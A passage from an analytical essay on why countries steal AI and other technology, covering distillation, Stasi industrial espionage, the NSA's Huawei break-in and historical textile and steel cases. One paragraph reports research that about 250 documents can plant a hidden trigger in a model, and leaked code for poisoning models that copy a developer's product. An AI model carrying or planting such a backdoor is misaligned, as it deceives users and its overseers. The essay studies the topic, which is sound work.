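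The chance of success also depends on how hard the thief tries. RAND's scale reflects this by separating a spy agency's routine operations from its top priorities. Suppose the follower could raise its chance against the strongly defended target from 0.2 to 0.6 by spending another 5. Its expected gain would rise by 12, which, after the extra spending, would turn a loss of 2 into a profit of 5. With a gap of 12 months, the same improvement would be worth 24. A leader would pay nothing for it. A run of successful thefts might therefore mean that the follower is trying harder, even if the victim's security has not weakened.

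Better defences might even make theft more tempting by widening the gap. Anthropic argues that closing loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months for the United States and its allies. The company would benefit commercially from both measures, so its forecast needs some caution. But if the gap did grow to 18 months, a thief with a 0.2 chance of success would expect a net return of 10. That is the same return it got from the weakly defended target when it was six months behind, because the lead would be three times as long and the chance of success a third as high.

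That result depends on the assumption that a thief can use technology 18 months ahead of its own as effectively as technology six months ahead. Evidence from an earlier campaign of theft counts against this assumption.

### What East Germany gained from stealing

The best measurements of what a country gains from industrial espionage come from East Germany. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used a database kept by the Stasi, the East German security ministry. It lists 189,725 items of technical information that 2,968 informants sent from the West between 1968 and 1989.

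Many of the informants were mid-ranking engineers. East German companies could send the Stasi lists of what they wanted. In November 1986, the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. In 1988, one informant delivered information on chip manufacturing and another delivered the technology for the chip itself.

Glitz and Meyersson used the Stasi's keywords to assign most of the items to 16 industries. They estimated each industry's total factor productivity, which is how much the industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They then checked whether industries that received more stolen information over three years closed more of the productivity gap with West Germany over the next three. Their preferred calculation allowed for lasting differences between industries, shocks that hit all industries in the same year and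 the size of the gap at the start. It also allowed for legitimate research, using patent applications as a stand-in.

Industries that received more information caught up faster. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much something typically varies) in the information received cut the productivity gap by about 6.9 percentage points on a logarithmic scale.

This might have been a coincidence if the Stasi had concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway. Two further versions of the analysis tested for this. One used only the changes in information that came from where the Stasi's informants already worked in 1970. The other used only the changes that came from productive informants who stopped reporting, probably in most cases because they had retired or lost their jobs. Both gave larger effects than the original analysis, though the differences could be due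 to chance. The stolen information also had no similar effect on how 18 other developed countries performed against West Germany, as one would expect if the Stasi kept it from them.

The overall effect was modest. West German productivity was on average 189% higher than East German productivity in 1989, and Glitz and Meyersson estimated in the 2017 version of their study that this gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. That would have lowered the ratio of East German to West German productivity by only about 2%. In the published version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), they estimated that the ratio would have been 13.3% lower without espionage.

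Both versions report that the returns were larger in industries already closer to the West German frontier, and that relatively few high-quality items produced most of the benefit. The first finding matters most here because the formula, with s fixed at 0.5, implies instead that a follower twice as far behind gains twice as much.

Electronics looks like an exception, but the amount the Stasi stole could explain why. In 1989, after two decades of theft, West German productivity in electronics was still 416% higher than East Germany's. Without espionage, it would have been an estimated 562% higher. About two-thirds of the stolen items that could be assigned to an industry concerned computers and electronics, so the total gain could be large even if each item did less good than it would have done in a more advanced industry.

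Espionage also tended to displace East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis thought the Stasi's technology programme failed partly because East Germany put more and more resources into stealing technology and too few into developing it. Glitz and Meyersson, who discuss her work, found evidence of that harm but still judged the programme a success overall. For a country considering theft today, the lost research belongs in c, although the country might not notice the loss for years.

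The East German case is ambiguous in the same way as the American record. Technology flowed overwhelmingly from West to East. West Germany was ahead and faced no trade embargo, so it had little reason to steal industrial secrets. But East Germany was also very hard to spy on. Moles had badly compromised West Germany's foreign intelligence agency, and one Stasi general claimed that about 90% of Western sources in East Germany were double agents. The study found no sign of West German industrial espionage on any meaningful scale, but it had no data to measure it. The case is good evidence that followers gain from theft, but it can't show whether West Germany held back because it was ahead or because stealing was too difficult.

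### The most rewarding gap

The more advanced East German industries gained more, likely because they had more absorptive capacity. An industry close to the frontier already has engineers who can understand a stolen design and machines that can make something like it, while an industry decades behind may have neither.

Andrew Lohn, who leads a Georgetown University team studying AI and cybersecurity, gave a modern example to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), he noted that an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on computer chips, is hard to build even from stolen designs. Keeping it running takes decades of experience, most of it in engineers' heads. Distillation also depends to some extent on expertise. According to Just Security, the benefit probably varies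 with a laboratory's ability to work the stolen data into its own training.

The formula can allow for this by making s shrink as the gap grows. If s = 1 − g/24, a follower that is barely behind can use almost everything it steals, and one that is two years behind can use nothing. A successful theft then saves g × (1 − g/24) months. The time saved rises to six months when the gap is 12 months, then falls as the gap widens further. The table keeps v at 10 and c at 8.

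| Gap in months | Share closed | Months saved | Net return, p = 0.6 | Net return, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.875 | 2.6 | 7.8 | −2.8 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 19 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 6 | 28 | 4 |
| 18 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 19 | 1 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | −8 | −8 |

A follower 18 months behind now gains no more than one six months behind. A thief 18 months behind and facing strong defences makes only 1, compared with 10 when s was fixed at 0.5. If this version is closer to the truth, a country that improves its developers' security and pulls further ahead has less reason to worry about making theft more attractive.

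However, the result depends heavily on the 24-month cutoff, which is arbitrary because nobody has measured the gap at which stolen AI technology becomes useless. With a straight-line decline like this one, theft saves the most time when the gap is half the cutoff. If the cutoff were 14 months, that would be a gap of seven months, which is about how far behind Chinese developers have been on average, so a longer American lead would weaken their reason to steal. If the cutoff were four years, a longer lead would strengthen that reason until the lead reached two years.

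The answer is also likely to differ between layers, since a distant follower could run stolen weights more easily than it could carry out a stolen training recipe. Lohn expects know-how to become easier to steal. As companies reorganise their work so that AI agents can do it, they record knowledge that only their staff used to have in digital files, which hackers can copy. A distant follower would benefit most, because it cannot use stolen designs without that know-how.

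Absorptive capacity affects which followers gain the most from theft, and suggests that a close rival is more likely to steal than a distant one. But it gives the leader no reason to steal, because a country with no gap to close would save no time even if it could use everything it took.

### How much of the gap distillation closes

Estimates of how much distillation helps are rough. Hindustan Times reports that researchers put Chinese AI three to six months behind the best American models, and that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. If he is right, distillation has been closing nearly half of the gap that would otherwise exist, which is close to the s = 0.5 in the example. But his estimate is one person's judgement, and it covers everything Chinese companies actually managed to distil, so it already reflects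 any failed attempts.

Small models can learn a lot this way. When DeepSeek trained one on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. But the small model started out far behind the one it was trained on. A laboratory whose best model is already close to Claude has less to gain from training on Claude's answers.

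In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point, and that the big improvements come later, from reinforcement learning. He knows the method first-hand from working at Zyphra, an AI company that trains on other models' outputs. He also thinks that Chinese companies could get similar data from experts at home, but distil because it is much cheaper and easier. If so, distillation saves them money and effort more than it gives them abilities they couldn't otherwise have. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a House committee, also said that distillation can improve a model only so far, and cited Chinese laboratories' published research as evidence that they are making real innovations of their own.

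CNAS replies that these companies compete in one of China's most cutthroat markets and would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation weren't worthwhile. That is a good reason to think the return is positive, but little evidence of how large the gain is. When an attempt takes almost no resources, a tiny gain is enough to justify it. In the example with c = 1 and weak defences, distillation would be worthwhile if it closed just 3% of a six-month gap, or about five days.

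Test results don't settle the question either. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract reasoning. This might be because science and programming skills are easier to distil, or because Chinese developers put their limited resources into the skills that customers pay for.

CNAS also argues that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's capabilities, other Chinese developers can freely distil from that developer's model. A theft that barely repaid the company behind it could therefore be well worth it for the country. The government would then have reason to tolerate or fund such a theft, even when a company acting alone would not bother.

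### A follower in a different race

Lohn doubts that being behind is enough to make a country want to steal. He told the commission that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently because it had a different goal. American companies want to build the most capable systems at almost any cost, to replace much human labour and eventually have AI improve itself. China, in his view, wants its models to reach as many users as possible, so it offers free ones that are good enough for many jobs. v is lower for a country with that aim, because being six months behind matters less if customers are satisfied with last year's abilities.

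Lohn supports this with examples of China turning American technology away. China's internet censorship blocks American AI services that the companies already refuse to sell there. Washington loosened its controls on AI chips in late 2025, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate in April that China had not yet bought any of those chips. Lohn infers that the Chinese government would rather build up its own suppliers, even if that means short-term shortages. It may also fear depending on technology that the United States could cut off in a crisis.

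Stolen technology carries its own risks. Lohn mentions research showing that as few as 250 documents can plant a hidden trigger in a model. He also describes leaked Anthropic code that included a routine for poisoning models built to copy Anthropic's product. China's government cares so much about controlling information that it might hesitate to rely on a model its rival trained.

Yet Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, the government has used rewards and pressure to bring researchers to China, and the main American developers have all reported distillation. Lohn therefore calls the incentives mixed. They may be mixed partly because officials worry about national dependence, while a company that needs a better model this year may not.

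The objection that China is running a different race is also weaker for distillation than for other kinds of theft. A company selling cheap models that are nearly as good as the best has to keep up with the best, and distillation is a cheap way to do that. Lohn himself says that theft both helps Chinese industry and undermines American markets and influence. If China wants its models to be widely used, it might have little use for the most powerful model's weights but still want that model's answers to train its own models on.

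Lohn thinks China's motives are growing stronger, mainly because the best models now give their owners an advantage in hacking. The previous year, the security company XBow had topped a ranking of people and companies that find software flaws for rewards, ahead of every human on it. A country that wants to break into networks or protect its own can't settle for a good-enough model if its rival has a better one. This raises v in the formula. If a month becomes worth 20 instead of 10, the follower in the first example gains 4 from the strongly defended target instead of losing 2.

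CNAS gives another reason a month might become more valuable. It expects that AI systems able to do research engineering could soon speed up the development of their successors. Being six months behind would then mean missing much more progress than it does now, and saving six months through theft would be worth correspondingly more.

Lohn's other two reasons don't fit the formula, because neither involves saving the thief time in building its own AI. Anthropic had not let outsiders try its Mythos model when he testified, so he argued that China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. AI companies also knew of thousands of newly discovered software flaws that nobody had yet fixed, and each could be a way into someone's computers. A country that was ahead might also want to know what its rival's secret model could do, and it could use a rival's list of unfixed flaws just as well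 as a country that was behind.

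## Why a leader may steal or spy as well

A leader might have reasons to break into the network of a rival with worse technology, though the argument that only followers steal assumes that it gains nothing by doing so. Breaking in would not save it development time, but it might want to learn how close the rival is, take the parts that the rival does better, prepare to sabotage the rival's work, or find out what the rival has stolen.

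Only one of these motives is to steal technology and build with it. The others are to gather intelligence, either to understand the rival or to act against it.

| Motive | What an intruder might copy | Type | If the leader leads in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning how close the rival is | Test results, plans, unreleased models | Intelligence gathering | Survives |
| Taking parts in which the rival is ahead | Methods, designs, software | Theft of technology | Disappears |
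| Preparing sabotage | Network maps, passwords, software | Intelligence gathering | Survives |
| Finding out what the rival has stolen | Training data, hackers' files | Intelligence gathering | Survives |

An intruder could copy the same software to build with it or to attack it, so the victim often can't tell why it was copied. The thief's own documents are better evidence of motive, and in one case some leaked.

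### What the NSA took from Huawei

Sanger and Perlroth's *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (2014), a New York Times report, and Der Spiegel's *Targeting Huawei* (2014) revealed that the NSA had broken into the network of Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone and internet equipment. Both drew on files leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to the Times, the agency began a covert programme against Huawei, called Shotgiant, in 2007 and had found a way into the company's Shenzhen headquarters by 2010.

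Der Spiegel reports that the NSA copied a list of 1,400 Huawei customers, documents for training engineers, and the secret source code (the instructions that programmers write) of individual products. Huawei sent all staff email through one office in Shenzhen, so the NSA could read much of it, including messages from the founder, Ren Zhengfei. The NSA wrote in one document that it had "so much data that we don't know what to do with it".

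According to the documents, the NSA ran the operation partly to find out whether Huawei had links to the Chinese army. An analyst also hoped that the company's plans would reveal the government's. The agency wanted to learn how to exploit Huawei's equipment so that, when other countries bought it, the agency could spy through it and, if the president ordered, launch attacks. It also worried that the equipment would let China spy in the same way.

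The source code was valuable technology, and Huawei was a major competitor of the American company Cisco. White House spokeswoman Caitlin Hayden said the government did not give intelligence to American companies "to enhance their international competitiveness". Neither news report describes the code reaching Cisco or any other company. On this evidence, the operation was intelligence gathering, although the leaked files may not show everything the NSA did with what it took.

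The Huawei case is also slight evidence against the idea that the theft record is one-sided because Chinese companies are hard to steal from. Huawei was a large technology company with secrets to protect, and the NSA got its email and code. But the NSA is among the strongest attackers in the world, and Huawei's defences in 2010 are weak evidence of how well Chinese AI developers are defended today.

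### Learning how close the rival is

A leader needs to know the size of its lead to decide how fast to develop its technology and how much to spend on protecting it. American agencies such as CAISI can measure the gap between released models without breaking in anywhere, but they can't easily learn how good a Chinese developer's unreleased model is or how much computing power its next one will get.

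Information about the size of the gap becomes more valuable as the lead shrinks. A leader two years ahead can misjudge the gap by three months without much harm, but a leader that makes the same error when it believes it is three months ahead may already have lost its lead. As the follower catches up, stealing technology to save time becomes less worthwhile, while spying to measure the gap becomes more worthwhile for both sides. A leader with a narrow lead might therefore break into its rival's network more often than one with a wide lead, even if it wants none of the rival's technology.

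American intelligence planners considered a similar problem in the *Quadrennial Intelligence Review Final Report, 2009* (2009), a secret study by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American spy agencies. The Intercept published the study in 2014. In one imagined example set in 2025, India and Russia are working together on superconductors, materials that carry electricity without loss. American experts combine secret and public reports to judge how likely a breakthrough is. They also notice that neither country seems very interested in American superconductor research, which "may indicate they believe they have a secure lead".

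Following the positional explanation, the planners reasoned that a rival that wasn't trying to steal from them might think it was ahead. The example is invented, so it can't show that this reasoning is reliable. India and Russia might just as easily have lacked interest because they were pursuing a different method, or they might have been spying without being caught.

### Taking what the rival does better

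A country that leads overall but trails in one layer has a follower's reason to steal in that layer. The United States may have this motive if Chinese developers run their models more cheaply. The motive fits the positional explanation because it comes from being behind in that layer.

China's commerce ministry claims that many American companies already distil Chinese models, but the July report of this claim by the news agency AFP named no companies and included no evidence. Distilling an open-weight model also needn't involve theft.

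The ODNI study is more revealing about what American agencies might do if they fell behind. Its contingency plan, "Technology Acquisition by All Means", was for a future in which the American technological edge had slipped, perhaps because a hostile group of countries kept new technology to itself or because foreign companies had outgrown American ones. The agencies would then recruit sources inside state research centres, break into research networks and plant software in equipment that foreign researchers used. They would also collect bits of unpublished information from cooperative students and professors.

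A country that was ahead, and expected to stay among the most powerful, planned to steal more if it lost its lead, as the positional explanation predicts. But the study doesn't show that any of this happened. ODNI called the plan a "strategic hedge", meaning an idea to experiment with in case it was needed, and stressed that it wasn't predicting any particular future.

### Preparing sabotage

Someone who wants to damage a computer system first has to learn how it works. A saboteur might copy the software that controls a Chinese company's training runs, find out which machines the company uses and steal an administrator's password, without intending to train a model. The NSA was interested in Huawei's products partly because it wanted the option of attacking through them.

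This motive doesn't depend on the rival's technology being better, or even very good. A leader may also have more reason than a follower to prepare sabotage, because it has a lead to protect. Preparing sabotage is a much smaller step than carrying it out, and a government may want the option without deciding to use it.

In ODNI's superconductor example, American agencies secretly approach India and Russia to break up their partnership and conduct cyber operations against their research facilities. The study doesn't specify whether those operations would copy research or damage it. Investigators at the laboratories might not be able to tell which was intended if they caught the intruders early.

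### Finding out what the rival has stolen

A leader has the most technology to lose, so it has a particular reason to spy on thieves. Current and former American officials told Sanger and Perlroth that the NSA was tracking more than 20 Chinese hacking groups, over half of them army and navy units. The agency and its partners had watched a group of engineers in Guangzhou steal blueprints for missiles, satellites and nuclear propulsion from companies in several countries. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA can spy on computers via radio, Snowden leaks show* reports that the United States had also targeted Unit 61398, a Chinese army hacking unit in Shanghai.

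ODNI's contingency plan linked this kind of spying to technological leadership. It called for active operations against foreign attempts to acquire American technology "in areas where we retain a leadership position". So even if the United States fell behind in some technologies, its agencies would go after thieves in the areas where it still led.

Distillation gives the United States a strong reason to spy on Chinese AI developers. Moonshot's training data could show how many of Claude's answers went into Kimi K3. An American agency that took the data to find out would be gathering intelligence, but it would also have material that American developers could use. Whether this was spying or theft would then depend on whether the agency kept the data from American companies.

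### China's allegations since 2024

On 18 December 2024, China's national cyber emergency centre, CNCERT, accused a suspected American intelligence agency of stealing trade secrets from two Chinese organisations. One was an institute that designs advanced materials. SC Media's *China accuses US of cyberespionage against tech firms* describes the other as a major "intelligent energy and digital information" firm, and dates the campaign from May 2023. CNCERT published two longer reports in January, and Global Times' *Two investigative reports show recent cyberattacks on Chinese tech firms* (2025) summarises them.

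CGTN's *China releases report on U.S. cyberattacks targeting a tech enterprise* (2025) reports that on 19 August 2024, attackers exploited a flaw in a document management system and stole an administrator's password, which they used to log in two days later. Cyble, a cybersecurity company, thought the charges notable because earlier Chinese complaints had relied largely on NSA leaks that were about ten years old.

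These allegations are much less well supported than the Huawei case, for which journalists had the NSA's own documents. The public evidence in the Chinese reports comes from CNCERT itself. A stolen password shows that somebody got in, but not who it was. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents* that the December accusation didn't name an agency. By April 2025 Chinese authorities were naming individual NSA agents in a separate accusation, though these names don't necessarily make it better supported.

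The State Department had not acknowledged the December claims when SC Media reported them. We can infer little from its silence, since governments rarely discuss their spying. The timing of the claims is some reason for caution. CyberScoop pointed out that American officials were then publicly blaming China for a major attack on telephone networks. China therefore had a reason to respond with its own accusation, true or not.

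If CNCERT is right about who broke in and why, American agencies have stolen technology while the United States led in most of AI. But neither target appears to have been an AI developer, and China might have been ahead in the materials or energy technology that the intruders wanted. If it was, the allegations would fit the positional explanation, though they would be harder to reconcile with the American government's account of its own rules.

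### A rule against stealing for companies

A third possible explanation of the one-sided record is that the American government has told its agencies not to steal technology for American companies. The White House (2014) set out this rule in a presidential directive on signals intelligence, which mostly means intercepting communications. Agencies could collect foreign trade secrets to protect the national security of the United States or its allies, but not to give American companies a commercial advantage. The White House's October 2022 executive order, *Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities*, repeated the ban and the exception.

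If the rule explains the one-sided record of theft, a Chinese lead alone would not bring stolen technology to American companies, even if Chinese developers were easy to steal from. American agencies might still steal a Chinese model to study the threat it posed.

But the rule can explain only part of the record, because it applies only to government agencies. It doesn't stop an American company from distilling a Chinese model through false accounts, which is how Chinese companies are accused of doing most of their copying. It also still allows agencies to do a lot. The 2014 directive exempted work to test or develop signals intelligence capabilities, and that exemption arguably covers learning how to exploit a company's equipment, which was one of the NSA's aims in spying on Huawei.

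Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, is one of the rule's sharpest critics. *The NYT on NSA's Huawei Penetration* (Goldsmith, 2014) called the American distinction "self-serving hairsplitting". In a later article, he wrote that he would be pleased if the United States could establish a spying rule that served its interests and not China's. But he added that he had never seen an explanation of the American rule that would convince people in other countries.

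William Plummer, a Huawei executive, made a similar complaint about the operation against his company, saying the Americans were doing "exactly" what they had always accused the Chinese of doing. In the dispute over distillation, China's commerce ministry has accused Washington of double standards and of seeking an "industrial monopoly", according to AFP's *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The ministry's complaint isn't about the spying rule, but its objection is much the same, that the leader condemns the kind of copying that would help others catch up.

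The distinction does matter to the victim. Huawei would have been worse off if the NSA had given its source code to Cisco as well as using it to spy. But outsiders can't easily check that an agency keeps a promise not to share what it steals with companies, and the line between national security and commerce isn't clear. Stansfield Turner, a former CIA director quoted in *The Ethics of Economic Espionage*, asked why America should hesitate to steal economic secrets if economic strength was part of national security. The line is especially hard to draw for AI, because the American government treats its companies' lead as a security matter. An official who wanted to help those companies catch up with a Chinese rival could argue that stealing for them protected the country.

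A leader also gives up little by following the rule against stealing for its companies, as long as they have the better technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. An official who believes this would see little worth taking from Chinese AI developers for American companies.

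The United States would give up more by following the rule if it fell behind, and the ODNI study gives a reason to doubt that the rule would survive. In the study's superconductor example, the agencies' final step is to assess "whether and how" their findings would be useful to American industry. Planners who imagined losing the lead were soon considering whether to help companies. The study came out five years before the directive, so it doesn't show anyone breaking the rule.

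Some evidence suggests that the American rule against stealing for companies is more than a convenience. *Norm Against Economic Espionage* (Rascoff, 2015) argues that law-like limits can develop inside the intelligence community without outsiders imposing them. If officers have come to regard such theft as improper, the rule might outlast the American lead for a while. The United States also renewed the ban in 2022, even though, according to a Lawfare article, the effort to make it an international norm had already failed. China and the G20 had made similar pledges in 2015 but had not renewed them.

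The same article discusses whether the United States should now abandon its taboo, so the taboo is under some pressure even while the country leads. It has never been tested in the most relevant case, a long period in which American companies trail in a technology their government considers vital. The record therefore can't yet show how much of the restraint comes from principle and how much from having little to steal.

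### What a leader doesn't gain

A side saves no development time by stealing technology in a layer where it leads, so only a side that trails in a layer has a reason to steal to catch up there. But either side may have reasons to break in for intelligence or to prepare sabotage, so the claim that a leader gains nothing by stealing is too broad.

This version is easier to defend, but it could easily become impossible to disprove. Anyone who divides AI into small enough layers can find one in which the thief was behind, so the layers have to be fixed before looking at who stole what. A defender of the claim could also dismiss a counterexample as intelligence gathering, so it helps to trace what happened to the stolen technology. If Huawei's code had turned up in Cisco's products in an area where Cisco was clearly ahead, that would have been strong evidence against even the narrower claim.

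The same test would apply if China took the lead in AI. American break-ins at Chinese developers wouldn't be enough to show that the flow of theft had reversed, because American agencies were already breaking into Chinese technology companies when the United States was ahead. American developers building their models with material stolen in the break-ins would be better evidence.

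## What happened when other technologies changed leaders

If theft depends on who is ahead, a change of leader should change who steals from whom. AI doesn't yet provide a test of this, because the United States has been ahead overall for as long as there have been accusations, but older technologies do. In textile machinery, space flight and memory chips, the lead passed from one country to another. In electrical steel, one company was behind one rival and ahead of another.

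A follower that can buy the technology, license it or simply go and look at it may never need to steal.

### Britain locks up its machines

Britain had the best textile machinery in the world in the late eighteenth century, and Parliament tried to keep the machines and the people who understood them at home. Parliament had begun in 1696 by banning the export of machines for knitting silk stockings, a craft the act called a "mystery". William Gladstone, who ran the Board of Trade in 1843, told the Commons that people had once thought precautions would let Britain keep such secrets to itself, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

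Under George III, the Gazette, the government's official newspaper, printed a summary of Britain's harsh precautions. Anyone who persuaded a skilled worker to leave for a foreign country faced a £500 fine and a year in prison, rising to £1,000 and two years for a repeat offence. Anyone who exported tools for making wool or silk forfeited the tools and £200. Statutes passed between 1774 and 1786 extended the ban to cotton, iron and steel machinery, and to models and plans. Workers who ignored an official order to come home lost their British property and the right to inherit more.

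People took technology abroad anyway, often in their heads. Samuel Slater learned to run cotton-spinning machines in Belper, Derbyshire, emigrated in 1789 and built similar machines in Pawtucket, Rhode Island. IPWatchdog (2017), an intellectual property website, suggests remembering him as an example of the economic value of letting workers move. According to History News Network, the Boston merchant Francis Cabot Lowell talked his way into several British mills about two decades after Slater and memorised the plans of the Cartwright power loom. He built his own version when he got home.

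*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses the Board of Trade's records to trace how the policy became harder to enforce and less consistent, despite officials' ingenuity. It also quotes a letter from Samuel Mearbeck, who got his cutlery tools out of England and reached Boston. The customs officers there asked whether he had sworn a false oath to get away. He answered with a line from a satirical poem that blames whoever imposes an oath, and the officers laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

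In 1824 a British parliamentary committee concluded that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop a determined worker from leaving. According to Hansard, it also found that many British workers abroad had stayed there because they wrongly believed they would be punished for returning. A law meant to keep skills in Britain was therefore discouraging some skilled workers from coming back. Parliament repealed the ban on emigration that year, but kept most of the ban on exporting machinery until 1843.

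### The price of getting round the ban

The debate over repeal left a rare record of smugglers' prices. Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery* reproduces a pamphlet by the country's machine makers that Mark Philips, a Manchester MP, read to the Commons in 1841. According to the pamphlet, smugglers charged 40% to 50% on top of the price of bulky machinery and 10% to 25% for small machines, with an average of 25% for a whole cotton mill. Philips also described an exporter who shipped 500 blades for finishing woollen cloth by calling them "chaff cutters", a farm tool. When the Board of Trade refused another man a licence, he replied that his machine would leave the country within 24 hours anyway.

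These premiums are part of c, the cost of an attempt in the formula for the return to theft. A premium of 25% was probably a weak deterrent, because machinery was a small part of the cost of cloth. According to Gladstone, even people who opposed exports had calculated that machinery added no more than 5% to the value of the goods. At that premium, a foreign mill owner who smuggled in every machine would have paid at most about 1.25% more to make his cloth.

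Both men's figures call for some caution. The machine makers wanted to sell abroad and Gladstone was asking the Commons to lift the ban, so they all had reason to make it look useless. But the exact premium matters little to the conclusion, since doubling it would have raised the cost of cloth by only another 1.25%.

The ban also encouraged foreigners to make their own machines. Gladstone reported that Belgium's exports of machinery rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though he admitted that 1838 was an exceptional year. He had recently met an Italian who took an order to Belgium because he couldn't legally place it in England. Machinery worth £500,000 had left through customs in the past year, and Joseph Brotherton, another MP, guessed that smugglers were taking out twice as much.

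Charles Hindley, who led the opposition to repeal, thought the government could stop the smuggling if it wanted to, by making manufacturers give it a list of every machine they built. He said workers and neighbours usually knew when a machine was going abroad. The Commons rejected his amendment by 96 votes to 18.

Hindley's proposal shows why the textile case is a weak test of the security explanation. Britain had severe penalties but never paid for the inspections that might have made them work. It was a leader with weak defences, and both explanations predict that such a leader will lose technology. Because Britain never tried strong defences, we don't know whether they would have kept the machines in the country.

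### When America had something worth copying

The young United States openly rewarded people for bringing in foreign technology. Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury Secretary, proposed in his 1791 *Report on Manufactures* that people who introduced foreign "secrets of extraordinary value" should get the same benefits as inventors. History News Network reports that state governments paid for smuggled machines, and that Americans in practice obtained patents on technology pirated from abroad.

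Immediately after making that proposal, Hamilton wrote that manufacturing nations usually banned the export of machines they had invented or improved, and that Americans already had some of their own that deserved the same treatment. In the same report, then, he wanted to take foreign technology where his country was behind and guard its own where it was ahead. This is strong evidence for the positional explanation because the country, its laws and its people were the same in both cases, and only its position in each technology differed.

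Britain had gone through the same change much earlier. *Trade Secrets* (Ben-Atar, 2004) describes how Edward III protected foreign craftsmen from competition in the fourteenth century if they settled in England and taught their trades. Under Elizabeth I, the crown granted temporary monopolies on imported techniques. England gave patents to people who introduced foreign skills before it gave them to inventors, partly because the English believed that continental technology was better. Once Britain had the better machines, it imprisoned people for recruiting British workers to go abroad. China's export controls on battery technology, in which it leads, follow the same pattern.

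By the middle of the nineteenth century the United States was a leading industrial country and a major exporter of technology. Ben-Atar argues that it forgot its years of piracy and became the world's foremost advocate of international intellectual property laws. In 1887 the Senate ratified an international convention protecting industrial property. Yet until 1891 American law gave foreign authors no copyright, and American printers reprinted British novels without paying. The country had many inventions of its own to protect but still had more books to copy, so it respected foreign rights in inventions first.

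The lead in machinery changed gradually. According to Macmillan's *American Mechanics and Technological Innovation*, a textbook chapter, American-born craftsmen had replaced British immigrants at the cutting edge by the 1820s. Learning from British technology also took more than access to it. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* found that what Philadelphia's entrepreneurs acquired, and when, depended on their markets and on technical constraints as well as on efforts to help or stop them.

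In the 1850s Britain in turn studied American machines. A volume catalogued by the Business Archives Council (1969) reprints the reports that Parliament received, including one in 1854 on the New York Industrial Exhibition and one in 1855 from a Committee on the Machinery of the United States. British officials toured American arms factories and bought machines for the government's gun factory at Enfield.

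In gun-making machinery, the flow of learning reversed when the lead did. But the British didn't have to steal, because the Americans willingly showed them round and sold them the machines. American developers can similarly learn from Chinese open-weight models today without stealing. If China took the lead and kept publishing its best models, Americans could copy a great deal from China without the record of theft reversing.

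### A steelmaker on both sides of the accusation

Most power transformers have a core made of grain-oriented electrical steel. The steel's crystals line up so that it magnetises easily in one direction, which wastes less electricity. The manufacturer creates this structure through a long sequence of rolling and heating, and can keep the details secret while selling the steel to anyone. Japan's Nippon Steel was the leader, and South Korea's POSCO was behind it.

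In April 2012 Nippon Steel sued in Tokyo for ¥98.6 billion in damages, alleging that POSCO had illicitly obtained its technology. Steel Technology's *POSCO says still negotiating legal settlement with Nippon Steel* (2015) lists a former Nippon Steel engineer among the defendants. Nippon Steel also went to court in the United States and South Korea.

POSCO won part of its dispute with Nippon Steel. Yulchon (2015), the law firm that represented POSCO, reported that South Korea's Patent Court had upheld decisions invalidating three Nippon Steel patents on electrical steel, while a fourth had expired. The firm was advertising its own success. The ruling also doesn't show much about whether anyone stole secrets, because patents cover published information and the trade-secret claim concerned information Nippon Steel had kept private.

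Nippon Steel and POSCO settled on 30 September 2015. POSCO paid ¥30 billion, then about $250 million, according to The Japan Times' *Nippon Steel settles proprietary technology lawsuits with South Korean firm Posco* (2015). That was about 30% of what Nippon Steel had asked for in Tokyo. SteelOrbis' *NSSMC reaches settlement in lawsuits against POSCO* reports that the three lawsuits were withdrawn. Nippon Steel said it could achieve its aims "to a certain extent" and had considered the state of the lawsuits, which suggests that it wasn't certain of winning. The settlement is a good reason to take the allegation seriously, but it left no court judgment that POSCO had stolen anything.

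Earlier, in 2007, South Korean prosecutors had accused former POSCO employees of passing the company's electrical-steel technology to Baosteel, a Chinese state-owned company that was further behind in the technology. One of the accused argued that the technology had really come from Nippon Steel, which helped alert the Japanese company to its own loss.

The positional explanation easily fits both alleged thefts. POSCO was behind Nippon Steel and ahead of Baosteel, so it had a reason to steal from Nippon Steel, and Baosteel had a reason to steal from it. The security explanation can also fit, but only under one of the six possible rankings of the companies' security, in which Nippon Steel was the easiest to rob, POSCO came next and Baosteel was the hardest.

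It may not have been a coincidence, though. Japan and South Korea are open societies and China is not, so Baosteel may well have been the hardest to steal from. Nobody has published a comparison of the three companies' defences. The alleged thefts also relied on former employees, who can take what they know out of even a well-secured company. And the case doesn't include a true reversal, since nobody has alleged that Nippon Steel fell behind POSCO and then stole the technology back.

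### The borrowed spacecraft

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and sent the first probes to the Moon in 1959. It was also far more secretive than the United States. If technology leaked mainly from open societies to closed ones, American spies should have struggled to get near a Soviet spacecraft.

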